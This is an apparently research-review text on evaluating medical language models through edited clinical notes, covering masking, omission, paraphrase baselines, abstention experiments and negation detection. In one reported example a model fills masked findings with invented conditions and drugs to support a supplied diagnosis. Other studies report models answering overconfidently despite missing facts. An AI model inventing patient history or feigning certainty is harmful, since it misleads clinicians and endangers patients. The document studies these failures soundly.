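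For decisive negations, a tester could reverse the filter and keep only the edits where the majority verdict differs between the two versions. This would be noisier because different physicians read each version, so a more cautious doctor reading the second one might change the verdict. Having more physicians read each version would reduce the problem but require more annotations. *Sense and Sensitivity* already needed 7,356 physician annotations to cover 2,454 versions of 671 cases.

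### Measuring the change

With an expected answer in place, the most direct measure is accuracy after the edit. For $N$ edited notes, let $x_i$ be an original note, $x_i'$ the edited version, $f(x)$ the model's answer to a note $x$, and $y_i'$ the correct answer to the edited version. Then:

$$\text{accuracy after the edit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i') = y_i']$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the formula just counts correct answers and divides by the number of notes. The flip rate compares the model's two answers with each other and doesn't use the correct one:

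$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \ne f(x_i')]$$

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If synonym edits turn ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy is unchanged, but 20 answers have flipped although the meaning stayed the same. A model can also be stable but inaccurate. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, MedGemma-27B changed least under most of the edits, but its accuracy on unedited cases was only 74.2%. A program that always gave the more common answer to each question would have scored about 84% or 85%.

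Both measures use only the final answer. Many models also assign a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities can change a lot before the top answer does. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The model answers "yes" both times, so the flip rate counts no change, even though the probability of "no" has tripled.

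Jensen-Shannon divergence is a measure that does register this. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the original note, $Q$ its probabilities for the edited one, and $M$ the average of the two. The divergence is:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and 1 if the model has moved all its probability from one answer to another. In the example, $P$ is (0.95, 0.05), $Q$ is (0.85, 0.15) and $M$ is (0.90, 0.10), which gives a divergence of about 0.021. A move from 0.55 to 0.45 is also a change of ten percentage points, but its divergence is only about 0.007. It still counts as a flip because it crosses 0.5, while the change in the example does not, despite its larger divergence.

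Jensen-Shannon divergence has no direction, since a move from 0.95 to 0.85 scores the same as one from 0.85 to 0.95. A directional test therefore needs a signed measure, such as the change in the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Yang and colleagues used this measure on short biographies, asking the model Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on average. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than after harmless rewording, so a tester looking only at flips might have concluded that gender hardly mattered. Vijayaraj defines a "latent flip rate" for embeddings.

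These finer measures require the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. Without them, a tester can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, but ten answers give only a rough estimate. Repeating the question also shows that the model sometimes gives different answers about the same unedited note, so a single flip may have nothing to do with the edit. If the output is free text, someone has to extract an answer before applying any of the formulas.

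### Why text similarity is no substitute

Measuring how similar the texts are can't replace that step, because texts with similar words can state different facts. A program can compare the model's two paragraphs, or the two versions of the note, but it reports only the share of words they have in common.

The invented note has 28 words. Changing "denies shortness of breath" to "reports shortness of breath" replaces one word and leaves about 96% of the text the same. Changing "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" replaces two and leaves about 93% the same. By this measure the negation is the smaller edit, although it is the only one that changes a fact.

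Similarity scores can also mislead when they compare a model's answers. "This is probably a pulmonary embolism" and "This is probably not a pulmonary embolism" differ by one word, but a doctor would act very differently on them. Two paragraphs that recommend the same scan might share hardly any wording. A high similarity score between the answers before and after a negation could mean that the model correctly reversed its conclusion by changing one word, or that it ignored the edit.

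Comparing embeddings instead of words helps with synonyms, because an encoder can give similar vectors to different names for one illness. But an encoder may also give similar vectors to "the patient has chest pain" and "the patient doesn't have chest pain", because both are about the same topic. Negation tests are partly meant to check for this problem, so using an encoder to score one assumes that the encoder doesn't have it.

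Text comparison does have a proper use here, which is to measure how large an edit is.

### Comparing an edit with harmless rewording

Suppose a model changes its answer for 15% of patients when a tester changes their gender in the notes. The cause could be the gender or the new wording, since every such edit changes both. Yang and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (May 2026) that no one can attribute a changed answer to the changed fact without knowing how often the model's answer changes when only the wording does.

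Yang and colleagues tested this on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They kept 919 diagnostic questions that describe a patient whose gender shouldn't affect the answer, and swapped all the gendered words. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. They then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence in each original question, changing about as many tokens as the gender swap had. The model changed its answer to 14.1% of the paraphrased questions. The difference is about seven questions, well within what chance could produce (p = 0.27).

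A 70-billion-parameter version was steadier, with flip rates of 7.4% after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases. For this model the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), which suggests that models can react to gender. But after subtracting the paraphrase baseline, the effect is 1.4 percentage points, not the full 7.4.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does, because heavier paraphrasing causes more flips. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased between 5% and 60% of the tokens in patients' cases and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, flips rose with the share paraphrased, from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home and from 5% to 13% on whether they should see a clinician. A paraphrase much heavier than the edit would therefore make the edit's effect look too small, and a much lighter one would make it look too large. To avoid this,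 the researchers count the share of tokens that an edit changes and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that share. If 50 attempts fail, they generally use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

They then compare the two effects within each case. Let $p_i$ be the original text, $p_i'$ the edited one and $p_i''$ the paraphrase, and let $d$ be the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for two texts:

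$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the edit changed the model's output more than the paraphrase did. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain. Pairing matters because the model is nearly undecided on some cases, and almost any change to the text will alter its answer. These cases tend to produce a large divergence for both the edit and the paraphrase, and subtracting one from the other largely cancels it out. Flip rates give only one number for a whole dataset, so the researchers repeatedly draw random samples of the cases and count how often the edit fails to produce more flips than the paraphrase.

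Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, a dataset in which Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' gender or way of speaking. It contains 800 versions of clinical cases, each with three expert readings. Gourabathina and colleagues had concluded that gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues reran part of that study on 100 cases with two Llama 3.1 models from 2024. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Because some of that many tests would succeed by chance, each needed a p-value below about 0.004 instead of the usual 0.05.

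Only 5 of the 120 were significant. All five concerned the smaller model and an edit that made the patient's language more emphatic, and none concerned gender. Comparing the edits with the model's own randomness would have given a different impression. By that standard, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant against the paraphrases. (The two comparisons use different statistics, so the paraphrases may not account for the whole difference.)

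To check that the method was not too strict for anything to pass, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, compared with almost none after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, made little difference. The method also detected the small gender effect in the biographies of professors and nurses.

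The null results call for caution because a study with 100 cases can easily miss a modest effect, so an edit that was not distinguishable from paraphrase may still have an effect. A paraphrase may also alter the meaning of a medical text, which would raise the baseline and hide a real effect. Length matching worked well for short edits but badly for long ones. When an edit changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the length tolerance, and all the others were too short. Short paraphrases make an edit easier to distinguish from paraphrase, so the length mismatch can't explain the null results, but it weakens the one positive finding, about emphatic language.

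A high baseline is also a fault in the model. If rewording a sentence changes 14.1% of diagnoses, the model has failed an invariance test in about one case in seven. Yang and colleagues show that the fault may not be specific to gender. *Sense and Sensitivity* instead examines whether models change their recommendations when physicians wouldn't, and wrong advice is just as bad for a patient if a paraphrase would also have caused it.

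### What the baseline means for the four edits

The argument in *Compared to What?* applies to masking, negation, synonym substitution and numeric variation because all four change the wording of a note. Its consequences differ between edits that preserve meaning and edits that change it. The paper was not designed to test the four as a group, and its results do not directly show how models handle them.

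A synonym edit is a paraphrase, so a model fails if its answer changes after one, whatever the baseline is. The baseline only helps explain the failure. A flip rate of 12% after synonym edits and 4% after other rewordings of equal length would suggest that the model has trouble with medical vocabulary, while 12% after both would suggest that it is generally unstable. The same scoring applies when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

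A good model should change its answer after decisive negations far more often than the baseline rate. If a model changes its answer after 15% of negations but also after 14% of one-word paraphrases, there is little reason to think it understands any of the negations. Accuracy after the edit, or the signed change in probability, is a better main measure for negations than the flip rate, because random instability produces flips in both directions but is unlikely to produce a consistent shift towards the right answer.

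Masking needs a different control because a model may react to an unusual placeholder such as "[MASK]" rather than to the loss of the finding. Ordinary paraphrases contain no placeholders, so comparing the masked note with one can't detect this. A tester could instead mask something irrelevant of the same length, such as the woman's holiday plans, and check that hiding the chest pain has a larger effect. For a changed laboratory value, the tester could make a similar change to a number that is irrelevant to the question. Yang and colleagues allow for such controls, since they treat the paraphrase as one of several possible baselines.

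Long notes also make the matching harder. In a 58-token question from a patient, half a percentage point is less than one token, so a paraphrase within that tolerance has to change exactly as many tokens as the edit. The hospital notes in PhysioNet's summarization dataset average 2,267 tokens. Negating one finding in such a note might change a single token, or 0.04% of the text, and a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that could change anywhere from zero to twelve tokens. For notes of that length, it would be better to match the number of changed tokens than the percentage.

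## Masking and omission of findings

Before hiding a finding, a tester has to locate the words that express it. A named-entity recogniser, a program that marks the diseases, symptoms, drugs and body parts in a text, can find most of them. Vijayaraj ran one on each note and replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the marked terms with "[MASK]".

Masking a quarter of the terms in a note may remove more or less than a quarter of the evidence. In the invented note about the 62-year-old woman, a recogniser would probably mark chest pain, shortness of breath, heart attack and warfarin. Hiding one of the four at random might remove the reason for her visit, or only the name of a drug. These differences average out over hundreds of notes, but the average doesn't show which findings the model's output depended on.

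Other researchers choose what to remove by its importance. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, had GPT-4.1-mini list the key facts in an exam question, pick the one whose absence would make the known answer hardest to reach, and rewrite the question without it. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) describes a coarser method, removing one of six categories of information at a time, such as the patient's history or the test results.

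A particular model may not rely on the fact that matters most medically, and a language model may be bad at finding the fact it does rely on. Zhou, Saha and colleagues, in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (June 2026), studied an encoder that judged whether medical studies were rigorous. They let GPT-4o mask tokens in 200 records and use the changes in the encoder's output to rank the tokens by importance. GPT-4o scored at most 0.029 on a measure of how well such a ranking identifies the tokens that drive the output, while two standard mathematical methods scored about 0.22.

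Once the tester has chosen a finding, there are several ways to remove it, and they leave different traces. Here are four of them, applied to two findings in the woman's note:

| Form of the edit | Hiding the chest pain | Hiding the shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|
| [MASK] placeholder | 62-year-old woman with [MASK] for two hours. | Denies [MASK]. |
| Privacy redaction | 62-year-old woman with ___ for two hours. | Denies ___. |
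| Deleting the term | 62-year-old woman with for two hours. | Denies. |
| Deleting the statement | 62-year-old woman. | (nothing remains) |

Masking a symptom leaves information in the words around it. A doctor who reads "with [MASK] for two hours" can tell that something began two hours ago and was bad enough to bring the patient in, and would suspect an acute symptom and ask what it was. "Denies [MASK]" shows that someone asked the patient about a symptom and the patient reported not having it.

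The underscores look more realistic, but in MIMIC notes they replace identifiers, so a model that has learned this convention may read "with ___ for two hours" as meaning that the patient was with a named person. Underscores are therefore better for testing how a model handles de-identified records than for testing how it handles a missing symptom.

Deleting only the term usually breaks the sentence. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), deletion turns a question about a patient's "overall quality of life in the given discharge summary" into one about her "overall quality of in the given discharge summary". Readers can tell that a word is missing and can probably guess which. Only deleting the whole statement leaves clean text, and this most closely matches what happens when a clinician or an AI scribe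 leaves a finding out.

### Findings that survive, and findings that change sign

The last step is to check the rest of the note for other mentions of the finding. The woman's chest pain appears only once, but a real note might repeat it as "CP" in the plan or "angina" in the assessment. If any mention remains, an unchanged diagnosis does not show whether the diagnosis depended on the finding.

A note in Vijayaraj's appendix shows how easily masked information can be inferred from the remaining text, even when all recognised terms are masked. The patient's sex is replaced with "[MASK]", but the pronouns "she" and "her" remain. Every instance of "pain" is also masked, but the note still includes the location of the complaint, "in various chest regions".

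A list of synonyms and abbreviations will catch many second mentions of a finding such as chest pain. A better check is to ask someone who has read only the edited note whether the patient has chest pain, and the edit has failed if they can answer.

Indirect clues are harder to deal with. The tester might hide the woman's earlier heart attack, but she still takes warfarin, which suggests a clotting or heart problem without proving she had a heart attack. Removing the warfarin too would test how the model responds to losing two facts instead of one. It seems better to leave such clues in and base the correct answer on what remains.

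A careless deletion can also reverse a finding. Deleting "Denies" from "Denies shortness of breath" leaves "Shortness of breath", which any clinician would read as a symptom the patient has. The tester has then added a false statement when they meant to remove information. Masking the word is less harmful, because "[MASK] shortness of breath" leaves open whether the patient has the symptom.

Programs that delete words at random can easily remove a negating word but leave the finding it negated. Joshi and colleagues let their program delete nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It can't delete "no", but it can delete "denies", which is a verb, and "not", which many taggers class as an adverb. Even a program that deletes whole phrases can make this mistake with lists. If it cuts "Denies chest pain" from "Denies chest pain, fever or cough", the note now implies that the patient has a fever or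 a cough. It is safe to delete a finding together with its negating word, unless that word also negates other findings.

### A placeholder is also an unusual input

Encoders descended from BERT, such as ClinicalBERT, learn language by predicting words hidden behind the placeholder [MASK]. Such an encoder has therefore seen the placeholder millions of times and could easily recover "breath" from "Denies shortness of [MASK]". But training hides words at random, so most of the medical terms near a gap stay visible, which is very different from a note in which every medical term is hidden. An encoder later trained to classify complete notes may also never have had to reach a diagnosis from a text with gaps.

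Models like GPT and Llama learn mainly by predicting the next token, and that training gives [MASK] no special role. They may ignore the placeholder, mention the gap, copy the placeholder into their answer or fill the gap with made-up text.

When accuracy falls after masking, both the missing finding and the strange text left by the placeholders can contribute. Masking irrelevant terms as a control helps to separate the two effects. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on complete notes, 75% after the tester masks some irrelevant terms, and 60% after the tester masks the same number of relevant ones. The placeholders then account for roughly 5 of the 20 lost points, though the two effects may not simply add up. The tester can also delete the same findings without leaving placeholders. If accuracy falls much less than it did after masking, the placeholders probably did some of the damage.

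A further difficulty is that classifiers give an answer even when the text contains nothing. Zhou, Saha and colleagues gave their encoder 512 padding tokens, which carry no meaning, and it assigned an 11.7% probability that the study was rigorous, so its default answer was "not rigorous". A diagnostic classifier may also have a default, so it would help to record its answer to an empty note before testing. If masking a note moves the model towards that answer, the change may only reflect the default.

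### What a model should do as the evidence disappears

If the tester removes the woman's sodium level, the model's output should not change. Removing her earlier heart attack should make the model a little less confident, but a 62-year-old with two hours of chest pain still needs urgent tests for a heart attack. If the tester also removes the chest pain, the note contains no complaint and describes only a woman with ordinary readings who takes warfarin. The right response is then to ask why she came. If nobody can answer, the output should state that the note doesn't support a diagnosis.

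Asking for a missing fact is more useful than abstaining if someone can supply it. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) makes asking a separate step before answering. A program compares what the patient has said with a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical facts, and lists possible explanations. It then identifies the missing fact that would best distinguish them and tries to obtain it. A language model receives the question only after it has been clarified. The framework did well enough in controlled tests on two tasks that its developers proposed trying it with real users, but they have not yet done so.

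A model that always abstained would pass any test containing only notes with decisive facts removed. Abstention rates on these edited notes therefore mean little without the rate on complete notes.

### Experiments that remove decisive facts

Machcha and colleagues applied their edit to 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank for medical students and doctors. Each question came in four versions: with and without the decisive fact, and with and without an option to abstain. They tested about twenty models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

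When the models couldn't abstain, removing the fact caused a median change in accuracy close to zero. This is odd if the fact was decisive. Exam questions contain many clues, so the rest of the question may have been enough to answer it. The answer options also help, because a model can choose the one that fits best. The models may also have seen the MedQA questions in training, but that can't fully explain the result, because accuracy held up on the private AMBOSS questions too.

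The researchers measured uncertainty by counting how many options a model would have to keep to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Removing the fact raised this number only slightly. Adding an option to abstain raised it much more, and they conclude that this option affects uncertainty more than the missing information does. I expect some of that rise is mechanical, since a longer list gives a model more options to keep.

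The clearest result comes from a small human check of the Qwen models. Annotators reviewed 50 questions and rated the importance of the removed fact at 2.4 out of 3 on average. They labelled 49 of the edited questions for abstention and thought an expert would abstain on 38. The models abstained on 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the questions where an expert could have answered.

The test shows that these models answered when they shouldn't have, but both the prompt and the scoring favoured answering. The basic prompt stated that one option was correct and asked for the models' best effort. The original answer still counted as correct after the edit, so a model that sensibly abstained lost accuracy.

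In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested more recent models. He took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of open-ended health conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Language models graded the replies. A good reply would point out the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question, rather than answer confidently as if nothing were missing. In a separate test on 100 MedQA questions, he deleted the whole description of the patient, added an option for insufficient information, and told the models they could choose it.

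The table gives the share of inappropriately confident answers.

| Model | Half the message deleted, graded by GPT-5.5 | Half the message deleted, graded by the other three companies' models | Patient description deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 15% |

GPT-5.5's results are much worse when it doesn't grade its own answers, partly because it was the most lenient grader overall. With so few questions, most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Claude had the lowest rate in the conversations and the highest in the exam questions, so a single score for "handling missing information" would probably be misleading.

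The rates for the conversations are probably too low. Two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. One rated 52% appropriate and the other 70%, while the four language models rated between 66% and 84% appropriate. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 37 of the 50 replies, so there is no firm standard for what counts as too confident.

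Afrasyab also checked what his program had deleted, which few researchers do. The sample contained 33 different shortened messages. In 24 of them the cut fell in the middle of a word, and 14 could still be answered. Seven were non-clinical requests, such as rewriting a text. When he kept only the clinical cases that he judged to be missing important information, the panel of graders found overconfident replies in 7% for Claude, 21% for GPT-5.5 and for Grok, and 32% for Gemini. The bad edits therefore don't seem to have produced the main result, although he did the checking himself.

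All four models chose a medical answer far more often, in 86% to 92% of cases, when the patient description was removed from 200 questions in MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams. These questions are short, and most could still be answered from the remaining text, so the high rates are less alarming than they look.

Models may have learned to abstain, but comparing Afrasyab's 10% to 20% with the 33 of 38 in the Qwen check does not establish this. Afrasyab's prompt invited models to abstain, and he removed the whole patient description, whereas Machcha and colleagues removed one fact. Removing the whole description makes an exam question much easier to recognise as unanswerable.

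*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5, on 500 MedMCQA questions. It left the clinical facts unchanged, replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and counted any other choice as a hallucination. The questions still contained as much information as before, so a doctor would say that the right answer wasn't listed, but the models had no option to say so. Afrasyab ran a fairer version, in which the new option read "None of the other answers is correct". His four models still picked a wrong answer in 6% to 18% of cases. Neither experiment shows what a model does when a finding is missing from a note.

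### Deleting words at random

Joshi and colleagues deleted words at random, rather than targeting decisive facts, and compared this with typing errors and homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel"). They call the deletions "redaction", but they left no placeholders, so these are omissions in the sense used here. The study appeared in JMIR AI in February 2026 and covered three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about medical notes. They identify the models only as GPT, Llama and BlueBERT (a medical encoder), so the results can't be tied to particular versions.

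Performance improved in 38 of 270 results and fell by less than 5% in another 113. It fell by more than half in 15, of which 12 came from GPT. The 270 overstates the amount of evidence, because it counts several scores for the same set of answers, such as accuracy and F1. The researchers' comparison of the three edits covers 72 results:

| Edit | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
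|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deletion did the most harm, and it was the only edit that never helped. The differences between edits were statistically significant but small.

However, the program deleted up to 50% of the words but replaced at most 30% with homophones. It could delete only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. If a ten-word sentence has five of these, a 50% deletion removes all five and leaves words like "the" and "of". A misspelled word is often still recognisable. It is therefore unsurprising that deletion gave the worst results.

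The improvements aren't necessarily good news. An abstract about cancer of the gallbladder had the official label "digestive system disease". The model classified it as a neoplasm, meaning a tumour, which was also correct, but the dataset accepted only one answer. When the program altered words such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model's prediction changed to the official label and its score rose, but the prediction no longer identified the disease as a tumour, the most important fact about it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that removing a distracting condition can help a model to focus. That may sometimes be true, but in a clinical note the "distractor" could be the finding that matters most for the patient's care.

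### A note with every finding masked

The masked note in Vijayaraj's appendix describes a 57-year-old woman with gastro-oesophageal reflux disease (GERD), in which stomach acid rises into the gullet. In the original note, her pain worsens after eating and eases when she sits up, and a burning feeling moves from her stomach to her throat and leaves a bitter taste. She also has asthma and a hiatal hernia, a displacement of the stomach that makes reflux more likely. With masking at full intensity, the note contains 28 placeholders.

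A language model then read the masked note and listed its observations. (The example doesn't say which of the study's models this was.) It copied one placeholder, calling the patient "a 57-year-old [MASK]", but filled most of the others with guesses:

| Masked text | Original | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| has a [MASK] and [MASK] | hiatal hernia and asthma | hypertension and diabetes |
| has used a [MASK] | bronchodilator | diuretic |
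| significantly [MASK] for her height | overweight | underweight |
| radiates to the [MASK] | upper chest | back |
| drinking [MASK] excessively | alcohol | alcohol |

The guesses are fluent and consistent with each other, but only the alcohol is right, and the rest of the sentence makes it easy to guess. Diuretics are a common treatment for hypertension, so a reader without the original would have no reason to doubt that the patient takes one for hypertension.

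The model's final diagnosis was GERD, as it was for the unmasked note. A flip count would therefore show no instability on this case, and an accuracy score would count the answer as correct.

But the second of the three prompts gave the model the diagnosis, so we would expect its answer to stay the same after masking. The first prompt asked for a list of observations with reasoning towards a diagnosis, but the list didn't name one for either the original or the masked note. The second stated that the final diagnosis was GERD and asked the model to explain how each observation supported this. In its response, the model added a history of GERD and past use of a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although neither appears in either version of the note. The third prompt asked the model to combine the two lists and make sure that both supported "the given diagnosis".

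GERD might have been a reasonable suggestion even without the hint, because the masked note still shows that the complaint gets worse after eating and better when she sits up, that something "goes up" into something else, and that there is a problem in her mouth. A good response would have named GERD as a possibility, pointed out that most of the note was missing, and asked about the gaps.

The final explanation contains at least eight claims with no basis in the masked note: hypertension, diabetes, the diuretic, low weight, poor appetite, pain spreading to the back, earlier GERD and the acid-reducing drug. A tester who records only the diagnosis can miss such inventions. The example can't be used to estimate how often models invent a history for a masked note. The list of masked terms printed with it also mistakenly includes "26-year-old male" and "chronic sinusitis", which clearly belong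 to another patient.

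## Negation of findings

Masking removes a symptom's name from the note, while negation keeps the name but changes whether the note says the patient has the symptom. "Chest pain" and "no chest pain" contain the same medical term, so a model that only collects medical terms will treat them alike. To reverse a finding correctly, a tester has to know how notes express absence and which phrases look like negations but aren't.

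### How notes express absence

A negation usually has a cue, a word or phrase that marks the finding as absent. "No", "denies", "without" and "negative for" come before the finding, while "was ruled out" comes after it. The most common cues vary by type of report. In the Pittsburgh reports from July 2000, Chapman and colleagues found that "denies" accounted for 21% of negations in emergency department reports but never occurred in radiology reports, which describe images rather than what patients say. "No evidence" accounted for 27% of negations in chest X-ray reports and 3% in emergency reports.

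Some negation cues are part of a longer word, such as the "a-" in "afebrile", which means without a fever. A cue can also be a single character. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (van Es, Reteig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "pale-, nauseous-, clammy+", which describes a patient who is clammy but neither pale nor nauseous. Some statements of absence have no cue at all, such as "normal heart size", which implies that the heart isn't enlarged.

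The scope of a cue is the stretch of text it applies to. In "no fever, cough or rash", one "no" covers three findings. If a sentence says that a chest X-ray showed no infiltrates (shadows in the lungs) and an electrocardiogram revealed a fast heart rhythm, the "no" covers only the infiltrates. Grammar doesn't always determine the scope. Chapman and colleagues compare "We did not treat the infection" with "We did not detect an infection". The two sentences have nearly the same structure, but only the first describes a patient with an infection.

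### Absence, doubt, past history and relatives

A note can also mention an illness without indicating whether the patient has it. The 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a competition for programs that process patient records, therefore included a task in which each program had to put every medical problem in one of six classes. Uzuner, South and colleagues (2011) call this task assertion classification in *2010 i2b2/VA challenge on concepts, assertions, and relations in clinical text*.

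| Assertion class | Example |
|---|---|
| Present | Chest pain for two hours |
| Absent | Denies chest pain |
| Possible | Possible heart attack |
| Conditional | Chest pain when climbing stairs |
| Hypothetical | Return if chest pain develops |
| Not associated with the patient | Father had a heart attack |

None of the six covers past illness. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) describe in *ConText* a program that does, by classifying each condition separately by whether it is negated, when it occurred and who had it. According to *ContextD*, which adapts the program to Dutch, it treats a condition as not negated, recent and the patient's own unless a trigger phrase indicates otherwise. The 62-year-old woman's earlier heart attack would be classified as not negated, not recent and her own.

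A tester can accidentally put a finding in the wrong class when negating it. Changing "chest pain" to "no clear chest pain" makes the finding uncertain rather than absent. Changing "has had a heart attack" to "no heart attack today" leaves open whether the patient had one years ago.

Programs could already do this sorting fairly well in 2010. Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation combined hand-written rules with machine learning and reached an F1 score of 0.934 over all the classes. This score weights every mention equally, so it mostly reflects the common classes and could be high despite poor results on a rare one.

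### NegEx, step by step

The NegEx program from 2001 handles only absence, and it is simple enough to run by hand:

1. Put each sentence on its own line and remove the punctuation.
2. Find every term that appears on a list of diseases and findings, preferring the longest match.
3. Ignore phrases that look like negations but aren't, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacterium. These are called pseudo-negations.
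4. For each remaining negation phrase, mark a term as absent if it comes after the phrase with at most five words or listed terms between them. For a few phrases, such as "unlikely", look at the terms before the phrase instead.
5. Leave every other term as "not absent".

Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,235 terms in 1,000 sentences from discharge summaries, using physicians' judgments as the answer key. They compared it with an older program that recognized six negation phrases and marked every term from the phrase to the end of the sentence as negated.

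| Measure | Older program | NegEx |
|---|---|---|
| Absent terms that the program found | 88.3% | 77.8% |
| Terms marked absent that really were absent | 68.4% | 84.5% |
| Other terms correctly left alone | 85.3% | 94.5% |

The last figure for NegEx overstates its performance because half of the sentences contained none of its negation phrases, so it could not wrongly negate anything in them. In the other half, it correctly left 82.5% of the non-absent terms unnegated.

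The five-word limit explains much of the difference between the programs. In "No fever, chills, cough, nausea, vomiting, diarrhea or rash", five words separate "no" from "diarrhea", so NegEx marks every symptom up to and including diarrhea as absent. Seven words separate "no" from "rash", so the rash stays "not absent" and the patient appears to have one. NegEx can also make the opposite error in a shorter sentence. In "no cyanosis and positive edema", "edema" is within five words of "no", so NegEx marks it as absent even though it is recorded as present.

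A doctor reading "no increase in effusion" would understand that the patient has an effusion (a build-up of fluid, for example around a lung) and that it hasn't grown. NegEx marks the effusion as absent, because it finds "no" with two words between it and "effusion", and "no increase" isn't on its list of pseudo-negations. Chapman's study of the July 2000 reports treated "no change" as a pseudo-negation, and an entry for "no increase" would work the same way, but someone has to think of each such phrase.

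NegEx correctly avoids marking pneumonia as absent in "cannot rule out pneumonia". It treats "not rule out" as a pseudo-negation. Even if it fails to recognise that phrase inside "cannot rule out", it won't find a true negation, because its list contains "ruled out" and "rules out" but not "rule out". The i2b2 scheme would class this pneumonia as "possible", but NegEx has only two labels and can't distinguish it from a pneumonia that the doctor has confirmed.

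Punctuation also causes errors in real reports. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* found that newer programs of this type mishandled numbered items like "1.No evidence of aortic dissection" and checklists like "Metastasis (−)", and that adjusting the rules didn't fix these errors. In that study, 39% of the important diagnostic terms occurred in negative or speculative statements, so such errors could affect many patients.

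### Rules against trained models

Van Es and colleagues compared three ways of detecting negation on 12,419 medical terms in Dutch records, of which 1,748 were negated. The first used ConText's rules, under which a negation cue applies to the rest of the sentence unless a word such as "but" ends its scope. The second was a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. Its input had a placeholder such as "[disease]" in place of the finding, so the model could learn the pattern "no signs of [disease]" once instead of separately for each illness. The third was RobBERT, a Dutch encoder of the RoBERTa type, closely related to BERT.

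RobBERT did best, with an F1 score of 0.944, against 0.913 for the BiLSTM and 0.857 for the rules. The differences depended on how structured the text was. In radiology reports, RobBERT scored 0.961, and the rules almost matched the BiLSTM, at 0.932 against 0.933. In general practitioners' entries, the least structured records, RobBERT scored 0.931, the BiLSTM 0.889 and the rules 0.732. Combining the three methods by vote gave 0.936, slightly worse than RobBERT alone.

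The researchers also sorted every error into one of ten categories. The counts below combine findings wrongly marked as negated with negations the method missed.

| Error category | Example (translated) or explanation | Rules | BiLSTM | RobBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "no abdominal pain, abrasion on leg" | 136 | 38 | 8 |
| Negation of a different term | "no further investigation of weight loss" | 121 | 24 | 32 |
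| Uncommon negation | "argues against a diagnosis of RA" | 60 | 44 | 17 |
| Speculation | "no eczema after all?" | 58 | 23 | 28 |
| Minus sign | "nauseous-" | 51 | 21 | 23 |
| Annotation error | The answer key is wrong | 31 | 12 | 28 |
| Wrong modality | "to rule out osteopenia" | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Punctuation | "no evid. for aneurysm" | 13 | 25 | 2 |
| Ambiguity | "without loss of function and concussion" | 0 | 32 | 19 |
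| Other | None of the above | 30 | 27 | 31 |
| Total | | 520 | 252 | 194 |

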